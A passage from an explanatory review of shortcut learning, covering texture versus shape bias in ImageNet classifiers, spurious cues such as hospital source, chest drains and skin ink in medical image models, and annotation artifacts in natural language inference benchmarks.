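| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

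The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing but only 28% after the finer shuffle. Smoothing should have hurt it most if it recognized objects mainly by texture. Newer training, with longer schedules and more varied alterations, raised the 28% to 62% in the same architecture. EfficientNet, although newer, kept only 24% after that shuffle.

The 800 test pictures behind these figures were mostly those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence. Such pictures may contain more evidence than is needed to classify them, so removing one cue may reduce accuracy only slightly. In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. That test was also harder, because the network had to choose among 1,000 classes instead of 16, so the selection of pictures may not explain the whole difference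 between the two tests' results. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes, with exceptions including corn, zebras and stone walls.

The experiment also removes much more shape than texture. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a network that kept 80% of its accuracy when images lost about half their texture might have done much worse if they had lost all of it.

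Shuffling also creates lines where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew such lines on unshuffled pictures. With an 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's score to 54%, and full shuffling reduced it to 7%, so the lines explain only part of the loss. The newer training may also have prepared the network for this test, since it includes pictures with rectangles erased or pasted in from elsewhere.

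### Why the shape-bias ratio can mislead

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict pictures. Participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. People in the original experiment may therefore have preferred shape partly because they couldn't identify some of the textures.

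Their second criticism is that the formula ignores how often a network identifies either cue. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Shape bias can also rise just because a network gets worse at identifying texture, as happened in the rotation experiment by Hermann and colleagues. The network trained on rotations identified the shape in 14.2% of pictures and the texture in 29.8%, compared with 13.5% and 48.2% for the network trained on labels. The drop in texture identification accounts for nearly all of the ten-point rise in shape bias.

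Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which tests the two cues in separate pictures. For shape, it uses white outlines on black of ten kinds of object with a distinctive form, such as hourglasses. For texture, it uses rearranged patches from inside ten kinds with a distinctive surface, such as strawberries. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. A network's sensitivity to a cue is:

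sensitivity = (1/N) Σ_i 1/r_i

Here N is the number of pictures, and r_i is the rank of the correct label when the network's scores for all classes are sorted from highest to lowest. A correct label counts 1 if ranked first, 0.5 if second and 0.01 if hundredth.

The table compares these sensitivities with the shape bias that Kim and colleagues measured for the same networks on the cue-conflict pictures. In adversarial training, a network is trained on pictures with tiny changes chosen to mislead it.

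| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Cue-conflict shape bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22 |
| ResNet-50, a newer training recipe | 0.83 | 0.67 | 21 |
| ResNet-50, repainted and ordinary pictures, then ordinary only | 0.68 | 0.54 | 23 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74 |
| Patch network, 33 pixels | 0.24 | 0.80 | 6 |

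The newer recipe made the network much better at recognizing outlines, but its shape bias did not rise. Adversarial training more than tripled the shape bias while making the network worse at outlines. Geirhos and colleagues had found that the network in the third row was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the standard one and better at locating objects in PASCAL pictures, and they credited its shape-based representation. Its shape sensitivity is higher than the standard network's, but its score on their own measure is almost the same.

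Kim and colleagues criticize the cue-removal method too, saying that it doesn't fully account for fine-grained texture and still relies on ratios. The first criticism is consistent with the finding that the filter leaves half the texture in place. The second is less convincing, because Burgert and colleagues compare each network's accuracy with its own accuracy on unaltered pictures, so a loss of texture recognition can't appear as a gain in shape recognition. Kim and colleagues also report that the method didn't detect the expected shift towards shape in networks whose training was meant to encourage it, but this test assumes that the training worked as intended.

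REFINED-BIAS takes its shapes and its textures from different objects, so the nearly equal sensitivities in the first row mean that a standard ResNet-50 recognizes an hourglass from its outline about as well as a strawberry from its surface. These sensitivities don't show which cue determines the model's answer when a picture of one object contains both. When the researchers used categories with less distinctive shapes and textures, the expected effects of training on shape were no longer statistically significant.

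### What is left of the original claim

Hermann and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both confirmed the original measurement, finding a shape bias of around 20% for a standard ResNet-50 on the same kind of picture. Such a network can still recognize many objects from white outlines alone, so a low shape bias doesn't mean that it makes little use of shape. The newer results also contradict the idea that convolutional networks are inherently biased toward texture, which Geirhos and colleagues had already rejected when they attributed the bias to the training pictures.

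Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted texture with global shape, and their textures included rows of bottles, although each bottle has its own shape. Burgert and colleagues use "texture" for fine, repetitive patterns and count the form of a single part as local shape. An eye or a beak is local evidence under either definition, and the patch network shows how well a network can classify images from such evidence.

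The finer shuffle can't show whether ResNet-50 uses anything larger than small patches, because it would also disrupt a network that used only small patches. Each piece of a 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of possible 33-pixel patches fit inside a single piece. The others cross a cut and combine parts of the picture that weren't originally next to each other. The coarser shuffle leaves larger areas intact, and the standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy on it. People kept 97% of theirs, so they didn't need the complete outline for these pictures either.

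The evidence supports the narrower claim that standard networks of that period relied heavily on local features, including both texture and small shapes, and failed more easily than people did when those features were disturbed. This difference is much smaller in networks trained with newer methods.

### Is texture a shortcut?

Elephant skin, unlike the horse tag, appears with the label "elephant" in every collection, so texture is not a spurious correlation in the sense used here. Geirhos and colleagues also found a similar texture bias in a network trained on Open Images, another large photograph collection. In some tasks texture is a core feature. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing the images caused large losses in performance for networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures, where a class such as farmland has a characteristic pattern but no fixed outline. Hermann and colleagues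 suggest that some ImageNet classes also require texture, because many of the dog breeds have similar shapes.

People can also use texture, as their 87% on the clearer pictures shows, but they seem to depend on it less when a shape is available. Texture becomes a shortcut feature when a network has to classify images whose surfaces look different from those in its training data, such as sketches or noisy pictures. It may be good evidence for a system that will only process clear photographs.

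The fingers in the tench pictures are a better example of a spurious correlation. They correlate with the label only because anglers pose for photographs holding their catch, and they would not help a classifier recognize a tench under water. Fingers are also a local shape feature, so a network with no texture bias could still use them.

### What could people have learned before training?

Anyone who looked through a few dozen tench pictures would have seen the hands. The many dog breeds in the list of classes would have suggested that fine detail matters. The effect of cropping was visible too, but only in the crops that go into the network. If the software draws the crop size evenly between 8% and 100% of the picture, half of the crops contain less than 54% of it.

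Before training the networks in this debate, researchers could also have learned from older classifiers that local features carry much of the information about the labels. The leading classifiers before deep learning counted local features and ignored most of their arrangement. The Fisher vector classifier that relied on the horse tag is one example. According to Brendel and Bethge, such models reached a top-5 accuracy of up to 75% on ImageNet.

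The patch network made this estimate much more precise, but using it counts as inspecting the data only in a loose sense. It is a modified ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet's labels, and it processes about 155 pictures per second, compared with 570 for the original. Its accuracy still reflects a property of the data, because local evidence is enough to achieve at least that accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues used the network to check how much local evidence remained in their repainted pictures. The version with 9-pixel patches scored 70.0% when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet and 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted version, so the repainting had removed most of the local evidence.

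The patch network, like any probe, couldn't show how much another network would depend on that evidence. Hermann and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same photographs and got shape biases from 19.5% to 62.2%, depending on how they altered the pictures and how long they trained.

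## What did medical image classifiers learn instead of disease?

Several medical image classifiers have relied on cues that are not part of the disease, such as the letters a technician places beside the patient or a tube doctors inserted as treatment.

### COVID-19 X-rays from two sources

In 2020, several research groups reported that their neural networks detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. They had taken the X-rays of infected patients from one collection and the remaining X-rays from a different one. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a dataset of this kind to find out what such networks learn (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020).

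The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from journal figures and websites. The negative images came from ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore indicated the label perfectly.

The network did very well on test images from the same source as its training data but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) reported an even larger drop with COVIDx, a public collection from the project behind one of the networks that DeGrave and colleagues had imitated. The network in that study had an AUROC of 1.00 on COVIDx's own test images and between 0.57 and 0.61 on three outside collections. AUROC measures how reliably a model ranks positive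 cases above negative ones, and guessing gives 0.5.

In the Spanish dataset, the negative images came from one hospital and the positives from several, at a different time. The dataset had seemed safer because all the images came from the same region and the same research team had published them. A network that DeGrave and colleagues trained on the Spanish data also did well on Spanish test images and badly on the other dataset.

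A drop like this doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a COVID-19 network's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second group of patients from the same institution. DeGrave and colleagues had checked two other explanations for their own result. Simpler models did no better on outside data, and the drop remained when Spanish X-rays counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in them.

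Their attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm, arrows drawn on the picture, and laterality markers, the letters or metal tokens that show which side of the patient is which. To test whether the network used the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect than the markers on the negative image, and none did on the positive one.

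Patients' shoulders tended to be at the very top of the positive images and slightly lower in the negative ones. Moving the shoulders up in a negative image raised the classifier's predicted odds that the image was positive by a factor of about 700.

To look for further differences, DeGrave and colleagues trained an image generator to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones. It made the lungs cloudier, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also changed the markers and borders of the image. The original classifiers reliably classified the altered images as positive.

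Testing on outside data can miss some shortcuts. Networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body in images from new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both datasets, a model that uses sex to predict the disease will keep some of its advantage on the outside data. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

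### Pneumonia and the hospital

In those datasets the source determined the label completely. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) had already found, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, that a classifier can learn the source as a shortcut even when the link is weaker. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai and Indiana University's network, three American hospital systems. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to go to the radiology department. The software that labelled their reports also counted pneumonia when the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

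The table gives the AUROC of networks trained on one or both of the larger collections.

| Training data | Same-source test | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The combined model scored 0.931 on pooled images from both hospitals, but when Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital separately, it scored only 0.733 at the NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai. The pooled score was higher because the model ranked Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, not because it had more training data.

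Counts of X-rays by hospital and pneumonia label are enough to estimate the AUROC of a rule that always ranks Mount Sinai X-rays above NIH ones. Among all pairs of one X-ray with a pneumonia label and one without, 73% have the first from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. In 25%, both come from the same hospital and the rule has to guess. In the remaining 2%, it is wrong. Its AUROC is therefore 0.73 plus half of 0.25, or about 0.86, without using the images. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 on their test set, in a check they added after an external review.

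Researchers trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones and 95.6% of the Indiana ones. The laterality markers helped, but cropping them out would not have removed the cue. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

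To test whether pneumonia models use this information, Zech and colleagues built five datasets that differed only in where the pneumonia patients came from. Each dataset had 10,000 patients from the NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and 5% of those 20,000 patients had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Same-source AUROC | Indiana AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
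| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the model did on the same-source test and the worse it did on the Indiana X-rays. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays had a pneumonia label, but they fall steadily in both directions from the balanced row.

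In the first experiment, however, the combined model also scored highest of the three on the Indiana data. The shortcut had inflated its score on data from the hospitals it was trained on, but there is no sign that the model did worse on new patients than one trained at a single hospital.

The problem also occurs within a single hospital. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 Mount Sinai X-rays came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Among patients X-rayed with portable scanners, pneumonia was more common on the inpatient wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

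### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the space around a lung. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show patients who have already been treated. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) measured how this affected a network trained on ChestX-ray14.

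Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraxes it missed were in X-rays without a drain. He then checked every pneumothorax image in the test set for a drain and found one in 80% of them. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. It therefore did worse on patients who had not yet been treated with a drain. These patients most needed a diagnosis, because a pneumothorax can kill if it is left untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

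This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the drain, because doctors may leave small pneumothoraxes undrained, and small ones are harder to see anyway. Removing only the drain from an X-ray would be a stronger test.

Data from a second hospital might not have revealed that the model relied on drains, because doctors there use them too. Zech and colleagues had pointed out in 2018 that such a model could fail in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a drain. A shortcut can therefore work across hospitals but fail at the stage of care where doctors would use the model.

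Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find such groups automatically, by clustering the pneumothorax images by the network's internal activations. A drain was visible in 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors and 84% of those in the cluster with few. The same method failed to separate known subgroups in a collection of limb X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such failures occur because training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant differences between images, so its activations may no longer separate images by those differences.

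### Ink on the skin

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) examined a network designed to recognize melanoma, a skin cancer, in magnified photographs of the skin. The network was already approved as a medical device in Europe. The study used three image sets, each showing 130 moles or melanomas, to test the effect of gentian violet, an ink surgeons use to mark skin. The ink raised the network's melanoma scores and its false alarm rate, according to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019).

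Doctors are more likely to mark a mole they find suspicious, so ink may have been more common on the melanomas in the training data. If so, it was a shortcut feature. But the ink may only have disturbed the network, as watermarks disturbed the cat and dog classifiers trained without them. In a later study, Winkler, Sies and Fink added scale bars, the small rulers that show a lesion's size. Four of the scale bars lowered the network's specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared, to between 0% and 43.9%, but did not significantly change its ability to detect melanomas. Counting the marked training images by diagnosis would help show whether ink and scale bars were shortcuts or only disturbances.

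### Contrast and sharpness

Zhang and colleagues studied the contrast and sharpness of the whole image, which depend on the X-ray machine, its settings and the image-processing software. Unlike a marker, a drain or an ink line, these cues aren't in one place that a viewer can point to. Someone might notice that one X-ray is sharper than another, but not that sharpness correlates with the diagnosis across thousands of them. Cropping can't remove these cues, and evening out the contrast could also remove signs of disease, which appear in an X-ray as differences in contrast.

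Their method trains a probe model to recognize one suspected cue:

1. Take 46,894 X-rays with no sign of disease, divide them at random into two halves, and change the sharpness (or the contrast) of one half.
2. Train a network to tell the halves apart. There is no disease in the images, so it can learn only the change.
3. Apply it to a COVID-19 dataset that should be free of the cue. Its AUROC for separating positive from negative patients should be close to 0.5. Then add the cue to one class and check that the AUROC goes to 1.
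4. Apply it to the dataset under suspicion. If it separates positive from negative patients there, the cue goes with the label.

The third step used X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, where the positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals over the same months. The probes scored between 0.47 and 0.56 on these images. On COVIDx, the sharpness probe scored 0.84 and the contrast probe scored 0.81. On three other collections, both scored between 0.45 and 0.56.

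Zhang and colleagues then trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and one on the Henry Ford data, and tested both on the other three collections.

| Training data | Same-source test | University of Wisconsin | BIMCV (Spain) | MIDRC (several US institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The sharpness probe was trained without any COVID-19 cases, yet it separated the COVIDx classes better than the Henry Ford classifier separated infected from uninfected patients at its own hospitals. The table doesn't show how much of the COVIDx classifier's failure comes from contrast and sharpness, because the COVIDx sources may differ in other ways too. The method also finds only cues that someone has thought to build a probe for.

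DeGrave and colleagues had also used BIMCV for their Spanish positive images, but took their negatives from a different collection. Zhang and colleagues took both classes from BIMCV and found no clear contrast or sharpness cue. The risk of confounding depends on which collections researchers combine, so they cannot assess it by examining one class alone.

### Recovering race from an X-ray

Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks could recover patients' recorded race from X-rays, even heavily degraded ones. If a disease is more common in one racial group in the training data, race could serve as a shortcut in the same way as the hospital.

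But such a network shows that the information is available, not that a diagnostic network uses it. Zech and colleagues' five datasets illustrate the difference. All five contained X-rays from the same two hospitals, so the hospital should have been equally easy to recognize in each. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, recognizing the hospital gave no advantage, and the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. The model's dependence on the hospital appeared only when the rates differed.

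To show that a model uses an attribute, researchers must change the attribute, its link to the label or how strongly the model encodes it, and then measure the effect on the diagnosis. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing method, ShorT, which tests whether a model's encoding of an attribute makes its diagnoses less fair across groups. Because ShorT relies on unfairness to detect shortcuts, it would miss one that affected all groups equally.

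### Covering the lungs

Researchers can test for shortcuts by hiding the diseased area, without first identifying the cue. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues applied this test to 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained networks to recognize five conditions from complete X-rays, X-rays with the lungs blacked out, and X-rays showing only the lungs.

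With a black rectangle over the lungs, the networks still had an AUROC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.72 and 0.60, so the networks were using more than those three facts. In a small sample of images with the lungs hidden, a radiology resident with five years of experience found 2 of the 35 conditions present, including an enlarged heart that was still visible.

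Some real evidence of disease may survive the masking, since fluid can collect outside the area that the mask covers. The networks trained on masked images are also only partial-input baselines. The networks trained on complete X-rays are better evidence of what a classifier uses. For all five conditions, they did better on X-rays without lungs than on X-rays with only the lungs. Part of this may be an effect of the masking, because two lung shapes on a black background look less like an ordinary X-ray than an X-ray with two holes in it does. Sourget and colleagues measured the networks' activations and found that the images without lungs were closer to the complete ones, which fits this explanation. On complete X-rays from ChestX-ray14, the same networks scored between 0.56 and 0.72.

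Sourget and colleagues ran a similar test on photographs of the back of the eye, with glaucoma as the diagnosis. Doctors judge this disease by the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and by the proportions of the structures inside it. The networks did little better than guessing with the disc hidden and reached an AUROC of 0.78 with only the disc visible, as one would hope. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only, the AUROC rose to 1.0. The network was apparently using the size of the disc, which isn't a sign of glaucoma by itself. Masking can't reveal this kind of shortcut because it lies inside the area doctors look at.

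### Editing the X-rays

The image generator RoentMod makes more natural changes than a black rectangle. Given a text prompt, it adds a condition to an existing X-ray while keeping the rest of the patient's anatomy. Cooke and colleagues used it to add one condition to each of a set of X-rays with no recorded finding, then measured how the outputs of four existing classifiers changed for the other conditions.

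When the researchers added one condition to an image, all four classifiers also gave higher scores to other conditions. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the prediction for hernia. Ark+ was the least affected, but its scores for other conditions still rose by 20 to 58 percentile points when the researchers added a lung mass. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the classifiers use any sign of illness as evidence for every illness.

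The reliability of an intervention test depends on the quality of its edits. A radiologist and a radiology resident checked 800 of the edited images and found that about 93% looked realistic. But an enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images that were supposed to gain only fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of the images edited to add each of the other conditions. A classifier that gave these images a higher score for an enlarged heart was therefore often right. The hernia result is harder to explain this way, because the edits rarely added medically unrelated conditions. Cooke and colleagues also acknowledge that the generator may leave traces that people can't see. DeGrave and colleagues' swapped markers changed less of the image and are easier to interpret.

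When Cooke and colleagues added edited X-rays to the NIH training data, the classifier was more accurate than one trained on the real NIH images alone. Its AUROC for pneumonia rose from 0.678 to 0.746 on NIH images, but only from 0.664 to 0.675 on PadChest. The generator that made the edits was trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital, so the new classifier may have benefited indirectly from this extra data as well as from losing a shortcut. Because each edited image was meant to have exactly one added condition, the classifier also learned a new shortcut, which was to lower its scores for other conditions when one was present.

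### Which cues could people have found without the classifier?

Checking where the images came from would have been enough to expose the problem in the COVID-19 and pneumonia datasets. The people who combined two COVID-19 collections knew that each supplied only one label. Developers could have calculated from the pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and the NIH that a rule using only the hospital would score about 0.86. A table of which conditions occur together would also have shown them that one illness could serve as a cue for another.

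Provenance shows that a dataset is at risk, but not which image features create the risk. DeGrave and colleagues found some of these features without training a network. They averaged all the X-rays from each source, and the markers and the differences at the image borders were visible in the averages. The records can also be incomplete. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that the groups in which medical models fail don't always match the information that developers have about their patients.

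A clinician would have noticed the drains and the ink by looking at a sample of the images. About eight of every ten pneumothorax X-rays in the test set show a drain, which a radiologist would recognize as a treatment. For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), Oakden-Rayner examined about 700 images from two public collections by eye. He found hidden subgroups, and labels in ChestX-ray14 that were less reliable than its documentation claimed, according to AuntMinnie's *Study: Public image datasets may have QC issues*.

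The reversed emergency images at Mount Sinai were just as easy to see, but they made up only 7% of the portable X-rays with a recorded department. A random sample of 20 of those X-rays would have included at least one reversed image about 78% of the time. Zech and colleagues noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand, and later worked out that the two departments used different machines.

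Detecting shortcuts based on contrast, sharpness and race required a trained model. The probes for contrast and sharpness can run before anyone trains a diagnostic network, because they are trained without COVID-19 labels. Hospital records could show whether race correlates with diagnosis, but only a trained network could show that X-rays contain information about race.

The masking tests on PadChest also needed trained models, and the tests have not yet identified all the cues. In some X-rays, attribution maps highlighted a pacemaker as evidence of an enlarged heart, which makes medical sense. In others, with the lungs hidden, the maps highlighted the edges of the image, and Sourget and colleagues could find no reason for this.

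## How can a model answer a language benchmark without doing the task?

People who write benchmark items have habits of wording, and a model can learn to answer from those habits instead of doing the task. The best-studied examples come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In 2018, two groups showed that a classifier could often predict the right label from only one of the two sentences, although some researchers had argued that solving the task perfectly would take human-level understanding of language.

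### One premise and three hypotheses

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), released in 2015, has about 550,000 labeled sentence pairs, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. The premises are photo captions from Flickr, and online workers wrote three hypotheses for each caption, one for each label.

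Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give the example of a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker wrote that there are at least three people on a loading dock (entailment), that the woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family (neutral), and that she is not taking money for any of her sticks (contradiction). Sentences like these are easy to produce, because making a caption vaguer keeps it true, adding a motive makes it uncertain, and adding "not" makes it false. Other workers wrote that nobody was there, or that the person in the picture was asleep, which contradicts almost any activity.

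The instructions may have encouraged these habits. Gururangan and colleagues think a worked example in them primed the workers. The example described two dogs running through a field, with hypotheses about animals outdoors, puppies running to catch a stick, and pets sitting on a couch. In the finished corpus, "outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words most typical of entailment, and phrases that state a purpose, like "to catch a stick", are typical of neutral hypotheses.

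They identified the typical words with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. The researchers added 100 to every count so that a rare word couldn't reach the top of the list through a few chance occurrences. Even so, none of the five words most typical of contradiction appeared in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions, so a classifier has to combine many weak cues to do well.

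Sentence length is another cue. Half of the neutral hypotheses have nine or more tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

### Classifying hypotheses without their premises

To measure how well these cues together predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier, on the hypotheses and labels alone. Using single words and pairs of neighbouring words, it labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label scores 34.3%. MultiNLI is a similar corpus with premises from more varied sources, such as fiction, letters and telephone calls. On its two test sets, fastText scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

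In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, with a type of neural network then common for the full task. The table lists the datasets by size. The MultiNLI scores come from its development set.

| Dataset | Sentence pairs | Hypothesis only (%) | Commonest label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | 69.0 | 34.3 |
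| MultiNLI | 425,000 | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | 150,000 | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | 150,000 | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| JOCI | 30,000 | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| SciTail | 25,000 | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| SICK | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Relative to the score from always guessing the most common label, the gains are largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two datasets for which people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. For the other datasets, people only judged sentence pairs, or software converted existing data into pairs.

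Neither experiment shows that a model given both sentences ignores the premise. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided each test set into easy items, which fastText had labelled correctly, and hard items, which it had labelled incorrectly. They tested three leading models that they had trained on complete pairs. The best, DIIN, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on its hard ones. On the first MultiNLI test set, it scored 87.6% on easy items and 64.1% on hard ones.

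A model that used only the cues fastText used would have got nearly all the hard items wrong, so DIIN must have used other information. The gap of about 21 points suggests that the cues in the hypothesis raised DIIN's score, but their effect may be smaller than the gap because the hard items may also be harder for other reasons.

### What a partial-input baseline can establish

These hypothesis-only classifiers are partial-input baselines. The procedure works for any task whose items have several parts:

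1. Choose a part that a solver should need, such as the premise, and delete it from every training and test item.
2. Train a classifier on the rest, with the original labels.
3. Compare its test score with that of always choosing the commonest label.
4. If the classifier does better, look for the cues it could have used. Poliak and colleagues calculated what share of each word's occurrences fell under each label. "Nobody" occurred 52 times in their count, always in a contradiction, and 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping" were in contradictions. For rarer words, such shares need a significance test.

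A score well above the baseline shows that the remaining part carries information about the label, but the information need not be spurious. One question in SPR, for example, is whether a participant in an event was sentient. Without seeing the premise, a classifier can work out that experts are sentient and a campaign is not, which is also true outside the dataset. FN+ is a clearer case of an artifact. Its builders made many of the non-entailed hypotheses by swapping in a wrong word, which often left the sentence ungrammatical. Poliak and colleagues checked 100 hypotheses that their network had labelled correctly, 50 entailed and 50 not entailed. Of the entailed hypotheses, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of the non-entailed ones.

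A score no better than the baseline proves even less. The four datasets on which Poliak and colleagues found no gain are also the four smallest. The network gave every item in them the same label, which might mean that there were no cues to find or that it had too few examples to find them. As evidence of cues in SICK, Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2014 finding by other researchers that negation and word overlap between the two sentences strongly predict its labels. A hypothesis-only classifier could not detect word overlap, because it sees only one of the sentences.

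### Rules about overlapping words

If every word of a hypothesis also appears in the premise, the hypothesis is usually true. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models had learned this as a rule, along with two narrower versions. One applies when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and the other when it is a complete clause or phrase of the premise. They counted the pairs in MultiNLI's training set that fit each rule and those that contradict it. The counts in each row include those in the rows below.

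| What the hypothesis consists of | Premise and hypothesis for which the rule fails | Pairs that fit | Pairs that contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. | 2,158 | 261 |
| An unbroken stretch of the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| A complete clause or phrase of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

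The word-overlap rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle about half of them with a second rule, about negation.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs, to test their suspicion. For each rule, they wrote five templates for pairs where the rule gives the right answer and five for pairs where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI: one that ignores word order, one that processes words in sequence, one that uses grammatical structure, and BERT, which had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text.

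BERT scored 84.1% on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, all four models were nearly always right when the rules gave the right answer. When the rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's average accuracy was about 16% for the word-overlap rule, 4% for unbroken stretches and 16% for clauses, and the other models averaged about 10% or less. When a pair swapped subject and object, as in the example of the doctors and the lawyer, BERT was never right. Each score comes from a single trained model, and HANS scores can vary from one training run to the next.

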